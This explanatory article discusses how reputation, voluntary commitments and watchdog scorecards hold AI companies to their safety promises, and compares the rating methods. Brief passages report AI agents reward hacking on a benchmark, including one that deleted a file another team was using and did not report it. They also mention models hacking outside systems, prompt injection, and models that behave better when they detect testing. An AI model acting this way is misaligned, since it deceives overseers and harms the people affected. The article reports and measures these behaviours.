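# Reputational accountability and watchdog ratings of AI companies

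## What is reputational accountability, and when can it restrain an AI company?

Reputational accountability is the restraint a powerful actor feels because others may think less of it and act on that opinion, where formal penalties are missing or weak. The idea comes from the study of world politics, where no global government has authority over states and multinational firms. It matters for AI because a few companies decide how to build and release the most capable systems, and the law does not require them to keep many of their safety promises.

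Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told CBS News he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Legislators have so far done little to take these decisions away from companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, tracked US state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding proposals made little progress, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

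### What the companies have promised

Voluntary commitments take the place of law. They are public promises, often made to a government, that a company has no legal duty to keep. The first large set dates from July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the White House announcement, names seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group had grown to 15 by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

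The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises. The companies would attack their own models to find failures (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, publish a report on every significant new model, prioritise research on societal risks, and build systems that address problems such as climate change and cancer. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

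Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with a new model. This report, now usually called a system card or model card, describes the model's abilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards in place. But if a company promises to "work toward" sharing information, outsiders have almost nothing to measure.

The second set came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),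 requires each framework to name thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment is the most demanding promise in either set.

The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's release but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. According to the Australian Government's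 *Second key update* (2025), a page about that report, twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, and implementation was mixed.

Governments have kept to this approach. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the pact as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that breaks it therefore mainly risks its reputation.

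### Standard, information and sanction

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, gives the most useful account of what a good reputation can do. It defines accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability therefore requires standards, information about conduct, and sanctions. Grant and Keohane expected information to be the easiest of the three to obtain in world politics and called sanctions "the weak point". The same seems true of AI companies, which have published many standards and a fair amount of information about themselves.

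The definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. It requires both sides to broadly accept the standard and each other's authority, which rules out plain coercion. It also requires accountability to come after the event, so requiring a regulator's approval before a model's release would be a check, in the sense of "checks and balances". A penalty for releasing a dangerous model would be accountability, though fear of the penalty may well prevent the release.

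Grant and Keohane describe two models of who has the right to judge power-wielders. Under the delegation model, power-wielders answer to those who entrusted them with power, as a chief executive answers to a board and the board to shareholders. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, calls the first kind of accountability internal and the second external, and thinks the external kind matters more morally.

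In a democracy, elections serve both purposes at once. A company has no equivalent, and its two lines of accountability can conflict. Grant and Keohane saw little reason to expect stockholders to object to behaviour that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. A developer that skips a promised test to release a model sooner is behaving this way, so its shareholders can't be relied on to enforce the promise.

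Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms of accountability that operate in world politics. The first four in the table rest mainly on delegation and the last three on participation. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor can lose | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation | Career prospects | A chief executive removes a manager who skipped a required safety test. |
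| Supervisory | An organisation for which another one acts | Freedom to act, or office | A parent company restricts what its AI subsidiary may release. |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | A ministry withholds a research payment until the developer hands over test results. |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from authority to liberty | A court holds a developer liable for harm that its chatbot caused. |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Sales, or cheap capital | Business customers move to another developer after a security failure. |
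| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support | Rival developers stop sharing warnings about attacks with a company they consider careless. |
| Public reputational | Peers and the public at large | Reputation, prestige, self-esteem | A developer drops a safety promise, breaks no law, and loses standing among researchers and the public. |

Reputation is one of the seven mechanisms in this scheme and also part of the other six. Grant and Keohane explain in a note to their table that superiors, courts, funders, investors and peers all take reputation into account when they decide whom to punish or trust. The separate category is for situations where the other means "are not available" but the effects on reputation are still widely known and significant. The body of the article uses a slightly looser definition, in which public reputation can work either without the other mechanisms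 or alongside them. The looser version fits AI companies better, because customers, investors and rival developers can all punish a company for conduct that no court would act on, and they usually do so because of its reputation.

The article's example of a firm under this kind of pressure is Nike. In the late 1990s activists attacked it for using contractors who ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, and the complaint was about fairness. Grant and Keohane expected firms with a consumer brand to feel such pressure more than anonymous ones, and media firms to feel it most, since they have little to sell except their credibility. By that reasoning a developer whose chatbot carries its own name has more to fear than one whose models run unseen inside other firms' products. (They thought very powerful states largely immune.)

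### From conduct to consequence

A bad reputation changes what a company does only if six things happen in order. The company does something that falls short of a standard. Somebody discloses it. An audience attributes it to the company rather than to a customer who misused the model or to the industry in general. The audience judges the conduct against a standard it accepts. The audience then imposes a sanction. Finally, the company responds, ideally by changing its conduct. If any step fails, the process stops, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which step it was.

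On the day of the White House accord, the process went a long way without an obvious result. While Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was presenting new products, the New York Times reported that executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu's account of the day includes both disclosure and attribution, since the report blamed the executives, but a sanction is harder to find. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That might have been a response to criticism, or the company might have waited anyway out of prudence.

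Judgements of a company can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink a drilling rig, the Brent Spar, with 5,000 tons of oil on board. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Grant and Keohane, who describe this case, also warn that organisations can overreact to criticism. After heavy criticism for building big dams, the World Bank was likely to avoid them altogether, even where a dam would have done good. Similarly, an AI company that is heavily criticised over a frank system card could respond by making the next one vaguer.

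The sanction depends on who is in the audience and what they can withhold. Staff can withhold their labour, and those who resign are hard to replace because few people can do the work. Recruits can go elsewhere. Customers can cancel, and investors can refuse money or ask for better terms. Officials can withhold government contracts or support stricter regulation. Rival companies can decline to share research and warnings about threats. Members of the public who buy nothing from the company can still withdraw political support, though this usually affects the company only through officials.

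These groups do not all want the same thing. An early release may please an investor but lead a safety researcher to resign. The groups also see different evidence, which is one reason outside organizations publish scorecards that grade the companies against stated criteria.

### When the threat is large enough to deter

A simple condition shows when the prospect of all this should stop a company from breaking a promise. Reputation deters a breach when

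p × a × L > g

Here p is the chance that the breach becomes known, L is the loss the company would suffer if every audience fully carried out its threat, a is the share of that loss that audiences actually impose, and g is the company's gain from the breach.

In an invented example, a company can gain $200 million by releasing a model early, without the tests it promised. The probability that the omission becomes public, p, is 0.5. The company would lose $1 billion if all its disapproving customers, staff and investors left, but most will complain and stay, so a is 0.2. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million. That is half the gain, so a company that cares only about money breaks the promise.

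Better disclosure alone would not be enough to deter the company in this example. Even if exposure were certain, the expected cost would rise only to $200 million, which equals the gain. With p left at 0.5, audiences would have to impose more than 40 per cent of the threatened loss, compared with 20 per cent in the example. This illustrates Grant and Keohane's remark that transparency is essential to reputational accountability but not sufficient for it. They also wanted sanctions to fall fairly consistently on everyone who violates the standard, which they thought depends on who holds power.

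False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make good behaviour less worthwhile. Suppose a company that keeps its promise still has a one-in-ten chance of the same scandal, as Shell might have said of itself. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of punishment by only 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the extra expected cost falls from $100 million to $80 million.

The condition is a simplification. An executive who approves an early release may collect a bonus and leave before the scandal, so the company may not act as a single rational decision-maker. The condition also requires a value for g, although being first to a new capability may be worth more than anyone can estimate. Finally, p, a and L are probably linked, though the condition treats them as separate. A serious breach gives insiders more reason to talk and audiences more reason to act, but it also gives the company more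 reason to hide it.

L also has a more basic limit, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, while the harm it does to others can be far greater. According to the Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even the largest possible loss of reputation would be far too small for harm on that scale, and it would come too late. Reputation is better suited to the ordinary breaches that come earlier, such as a missing report or a skipped test. Keohane made a similar argument about multinational corporations. He thought early warnings and moderate damage to their reputations could lead firms to set up their own controls, and that firms sensitive to the public interest would gain in reputation.

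### Accountability as the management of reputation

Busuioc and Lodge (2016) argue in *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* that accountability is itself a way of managing one's reputation before different audiences, both for those who give an account and for those who demand one. This reverses the view taken so far, in which reputation is a tool that outsiders use on a company. They start from two facts that the usual theory explains badly: public agencies often volunteer for more scrutiny than the law requires, and the bodies meant to scrutinise them often do not bother.

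An organisation benefits from being seen as accountable, and if it volunteers to give an account, it can choose the procedure and the audience. The European Central Bank, for example, offered regular hearings of its president before a committee of the European Parliament, although no rule required it to. These mild hearings helped the bank answer critics who called it unaccountable, and perhaps avoid stricter scrutiny, while the Parliament gained a privileged role as overseer. Busuioc and Lodge also cite a study in which the great majority of procedures that agencies adopted voluntarily were less stringent than those required by statute.

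Their evidence concerns public bodies and may not fully apply to companies. But a developer that writes its own safety framework, runs most of the tests and publishes the results clearly resembles those bodies. Its promises are not necessarily a sham. Busuioc and Lodge allow that organisations can come to believe in the standards they perform for others, and that those that never do may still keep to them for fear of being caught.

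The second point bears on a, the share of the threatened loss that audiences impose. The deterrence condition treats it as a fixed number, but for Busuioc and Lodge it would depend on what the audience's own reputation requires. Legislators and journalists, for whom oversight is one task among many, tend to ignore an agency until a scandal makes their inattention embarrassing. Ombudsmen and auditors are more diligent because their reputations depend entirely on oversight. If AI follows the same pattern, a company can expect long periods when a is close to zero, interrupted by short periods of intense attention, and the steadiest scrutiny will come from organisations that exist to provide it.

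## How are AI companies graded on safety, and what do the grades measure?

Several organisations now provide this steadier scrutiny, usually by publishing a scorecard. They differ mainly in what they accept as evidence. An expert panel can weigh everything publicly known about a company. Researchers can also mark its written safety policy against a checklist, or look for proof that it kept each of its promises. A company can do well by one method and badly by another.

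### An expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year and uses a panel to assign the grades. The institute says the index makes safety practices visible and comparable in order to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies. The institute chose them mainly because they build the most capable models, and it included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

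The institute's staff first gathered evidence on 37 indicators, until 3 June 2026. An indicator is a single practice or fact, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find dangerous flaws in its models or publishes its whistleblowing policy. The staff used system cards, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, mostly about matters that companies rarely disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. The other four did not, including xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition.

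The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute did not set weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade for current harms mostly on safety benchmarks while another gave more weight to lawsuits over suicides. A company's score for each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

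| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Average of the six printed domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The last column is a recalculation, and it does not match the published scores. Anthropic, for example, received C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. On the American grade-point scale that the index uses, this gives

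(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published figure is 2.66. The likeliest explanation is that the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds down when it prints a letter. Anthropic's overall 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet the index prints C+. Similarly, xAI's 0.65 appears as an F, although a D- starts at 0.7. If the domain letters follow the same rule, they will always understate the score, and for all nine companies the published figure is indeed the higher one. Rounding to the nearest letter would have produced errors in both directions. (The institute isn't entirely consistent about this. Its results table gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it says C+.)

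No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, and six failed. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for it and earned their marks mostly for research and for supporting outside researchers. Reported events also affected the grades. xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children. Anthropic had the best grade in that domain but drew criticism for its military work.

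### Criteria applied to documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, graded the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), examined what each company had formally committed to do. They read only the frameworks and ignored system cards, research papers and news.

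Researchers scored the companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept for each kind of danger, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores run from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100 per cent. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

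Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 of the United Arab Emirates with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18.

These figures are low partly because the companies are held to practices that nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues therefore added a less demanding comparison, an imaginary company that matches the best score among the twelve companies on every criterion. It would get 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75 per cent and the median company 20. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median score for this was zero. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk is acceptable,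 so there was little good practice to copy.

These percentages describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Promises checked one by one

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a more direct test, because the companies all signed much the same text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. It divides the promise to protect model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) into three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

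A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a public document, published by the company, showing that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. They searched the companies' websites, papers and system cards, and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded news reports, leaks and anything published after 31 December 2024.

The average score across 16 companies was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, the equivalent of 25 indicators out of 30, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, the equivalent of four. Apple was the last to sign and had only about five months to build a public record. Companies scored worst on model-weight security, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

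A company can score zero without having broken a promise. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about securing weights was a poor fit for them. The commitments also don't specify, for example, how much a company must do to "advance AI safety research", and a yes-or-no score would be the same for a large research programme and a small one.

AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies more broadly on what they were doing to avert catastrophic risks. Its scores are out of date because Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 survey of related work. The institute still uses the project's record of the companies' safety research and adds newer papers.

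### Tests of the models themselves

All these scorecards depend heavily on what companies write down. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which depends on how models behave instead. It contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Some benchmarks measure how easily an attacker can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure how agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, behave while working for a user.

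The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check that scores a task without doing the task properly. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The benchmark tests such small offences because they may predict worse conduct when more is at stake, according to Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

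OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so small differences among the leaders may be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 50 per cent is not.

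These grades are for models and are hard to turn into a grade for a company. Google's results range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, depending on the model. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another behaviour-based index on the same day. It combines five evaluations and measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

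Testing a released model leaves out much of what the other scorecards try to cover, since a company with poor security and no emergency plan can still produce a well-behaved model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but that the risk also depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally.

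| Scorecard | What it grades | Who decides | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices as a whole | Seven outside reviewers | Public documents, news, benchmarks, company survey | Anything companies keep to themselves |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety frameworks | SaferAI researchers | The text of each framework | Whether the company follows its framework |
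| Wang and colleagues | Promises made to the White House | Four university researchers | The companies' own publications | Work that companies did not publish, and its quality |
| Gray Swan | The behaviour of individual models | Gray Swan researchers | Tests on models | Security, governance and use inside the company |

### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in their scoring can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and the others could in principle be met in private. The low scores for model-weight security are the hardest to interpret, since a company may have good reason not to publish details of its security that could help thieves.

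A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores 0, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. The score therefore gives both companies a reason to publish a page about security, but no reason to spend money on it.

Wang and colleagues can reasonably defend their rule. The companies made their promises in public and often praise transparency, and most could probably say more without harming their security or profits. And if companies got the benefit of the doubt when they disclosed nothing, the least open ones would have the best records. But the rule supports a conclusion about accountability better than one about safety. An average of 17 per cent shows that the public has almost no evidence about how these companies protect their weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are easy to steal.

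The Future of Life Institute deals with the same problem by choosing indicators for which evidence exists. For example, it does not grade companies on how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. This avoids unfair zeros but leaves out one of the most important safety practices. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

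Chinese companies are harder to grade because they make fewer voluntary promises and work under more binding rules than American ones. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It's unclear how much this helped. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks even though neither had published one, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek, which hadn't published one either, got an F.

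A company can avoid a low grade by not publishing a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only companies that had published one, which left out six that had promised one in Seoul but not delivered it, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Cohere did publish a framework and came last with 8 per cent.

### Policy, practice and claims that nobody can check

A company may not keep the promises in its written policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Their method could not account for this because it scores frameworks at face value. It also scores whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if a model would be dangerous long before reaching it, and for promising an outside audit even if the auditor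 is incompetent.

The AI Safety Index does better here because its reviewers can compare a company's policies with its conduct. For example, the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a former employee from criticising it. Reviewers can make this comparison only when the conduct has become public, usually through a court case or a journalist.

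Much of the remaining evidence is companies' statements about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify these and "must assume official reports are truthful". If a company reports that it tested a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon and found little cause for concern, the reviewers can judge how well the company describes the test, but they cannot repeat the test under the same conditions and do not know which results the company left out.

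Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that more access would not be enough. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If that is right, even an honest company that allowed full outside inspection could not prove that it deserves an A in existential safety, and the low grades in that domain would partly reflect the state of the science.

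Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its conclusions. Such reports could give future reviewers evidence that does not come from the company alone, but only about companies that agree to them.

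### How much depends on the reviewers

Because the panel can choose its own weights, a reviewer who learns that a company retaliated against a whistleblower can treat this as more important than an excellent written policy, which a fixed formula might not allow. The drawback is that readers can't tell why a company received its grade. The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

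One reviewer's opinion can change the order of companies with close scores. Suppose four reviewers grade a company's governance, and one of them changes a B to a D. The domain average falls by half a point and the overall score by about 0.08. That would not change the order of the top four companies, which are at least 0.27 apart. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful, because they are only 0.01 apart and a change of this size would be enough to reverse them.

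*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) suggests reducing the influence of individual reviewers through Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, see how the others graded, and then grade again. The paper's rubric runs from A to F and breaks its criteria down into 21 indicators. SaferAI reduces individual influence by publishing its reasons for every score, so that readers can disagree with a particular one. Its researchers still had to decide how much each of the 65 criteria should count, and whether a passage addressed a criterion "partially" (25 per cent) or "moderately" (50 per cent).

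### Why the same company ranks differently

How Meta and Google DeepMind rank against each other depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20. Google DeepMind scored far higher than Meta on both AI Lab Watch (20 per cent to 5) and the AI Safety Index (2.01 to 1.32).

Stelling and colleagues' explanation is that they graded only commitments. Meta's framework describes in detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what the company will monitor after release. Google DeepMind more often says in its framework that it may do something if it sees fit. The other two scorecards also give credit for research and model cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show. This explanation is plausible, though a difference of one percentage point hardly needs one. The two companies have the same total score across the three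 groups of criteria other than governance.

The choice of evidence can't fully explain the difference, however. For its safety-frameworks domain, the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but the index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The frameworks had changed between the two assessments, and the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Either could account for the difference.

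The scorecards agree more about which companies rank highest. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first two places in the AI Safety Index and in SaferAI's study, and both are among the six best in the study by Wang and colleagues. This might mean that they are the safest, or only that they publish the most, since all three scorecards reward publication. Gray Swan's results help a little to separate these explanations, because a model's rate of cheating doesn't depend on how much its developer publishes. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is independent evidence in their favour, but it covers only one type of behaviour, and the order was different on prompt injection.

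### Who does the grading

One objection to the AI Safety Index is that a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, runs it. In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed that statement. A company could therefore lose marks for believing that a ban is mistaken.

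The institute's main answer is its procedure. Its staff assemble the evidence but give no grades, it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and each reviewer may ignore indicators that seem irrelevant. The statement also has little effect on the overall score. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if a reviewer weighted all domains and indicators equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the score. That is 0.07 points on a scale that ends at 4.3, less than a fifth of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

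This deals with the complaint about the statement, but the institute's choice of domains matters much more. Existential safety makes up a sixth of every company's grade, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without that domain, the average of Anthropic's printed letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.80. The other companies' averages would rise too, and the nine companies would stay in the same order. Whether including existential safety is unfair depends on how seriously one takes the danger of losing control of AI, and a reader who takes it very seriously may think a sixth is too little.

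Other graders also have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. G42's high ranking need not involve favouritism, since a company that gets help from the people who design the criteria will naturally write a framework that meets more of them. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal, but pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it tests. Nvidia has not obviously benefited, since prompt injection attacks on its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

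Evaluators need access, money or expertise, and AI companies have plenty of all three, so complete independence is probably rare. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports many open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Readers can at least prefer scorecards whose makers disclose their ties to AI companies and publish enough evidence for others to redo the grading.

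### Better grades without better safety

One easy way for a company to raise its safety grade is to change the wording of its framework. A company with the median score in each of SaferAI's four groups would get about 18 per cent overall. If it copied its peers' best governance provisions into its framework, its governance score would rise from 20 to 75 per cent. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, so its overall score would rise by nearly 14 points to about 32 per cent, just behind OpenAI, without the company running any additional tests. The score does not cover what happens after publication, so it would not show whether anyone in the company had gained more power to stop a dangerous release.

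Companies can earn some credit with even less work by signing commitments. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index record whether a company took part in a voluntary scheme, answered the survey or endorsed the superintelligence statement. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, those five would be worth up to 0.36 points of the overall score, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the five require work, such as the detailed reports that companies submit under the G7's scheme for AI developers, but others need little more than a signature. In the frameworks domain, companies without a safety framework got some credit for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

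The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Most of the suggestions would be real improvements, and some would take more than modest effort, such as Anthropic restoring its weakened pause commitment or OpenAI removing its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers. But a company can pick the easy items, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, and skip the hard ones. Because the overall score is an average, good marks for information sharing can offset an F in existential safety.

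Behavioural tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but a developer can train a model to do well on them. Cotra warns that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to know whether training made the model more trustworthy or only taught it to pass. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and collects new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. These measures make it much harder for a model to memorise the answers, but they are less effective against a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

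Some of this gaming may still do some good. A company that changes "may" to "will" to gain a few percentage points has made a clearer promise. If it later breaks that promise, an employee who knows about it can point to a definite standard.

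## What do whistleblowers and journalists reveal that ratings cannot?

An employee at an AI company may know things that no outside grader can find out. Scorecards are based mostly on what companies publish, and a company has little reason to publish that it hurried a test or overruled its safety staff. The public usually learns such facts from insiders, leaked documents and reporters.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through testing GPT-4o to meet a launch date the company had set itself. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) cited the report in a letter to Sam Altman, noting that it quoted several employees who said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety protocols. A system card would not show that the people who ran the tests thought they had too little time.

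Leaks can also expose projects that a company never meant to announce. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained internal xAI documents about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model to recognise emotions. The Future of Life Institute, which describes the leak in its index, found that xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025.

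### Where an insider can take a concern

| Route | Who hears of it | What the discloser risks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Managers, perhaps the board | Quiet retaliation, or no response |
| Regulator | Officials | Dismissal, if the law does not cover the subject |
| Press | Everyone | Dismissal, and a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality |
| Public resignation | Everyone, including colleagues and recruits | Salary, unvested shares and perhaps future jobs |

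The safest ways for an employee to raise a concern reach the fewest people. An internal report informs only the company, and a regulator may keep what it learns confidential. A journalist can reach everyone who might penalize the company, but an employee who talks to one has much less legal protection.

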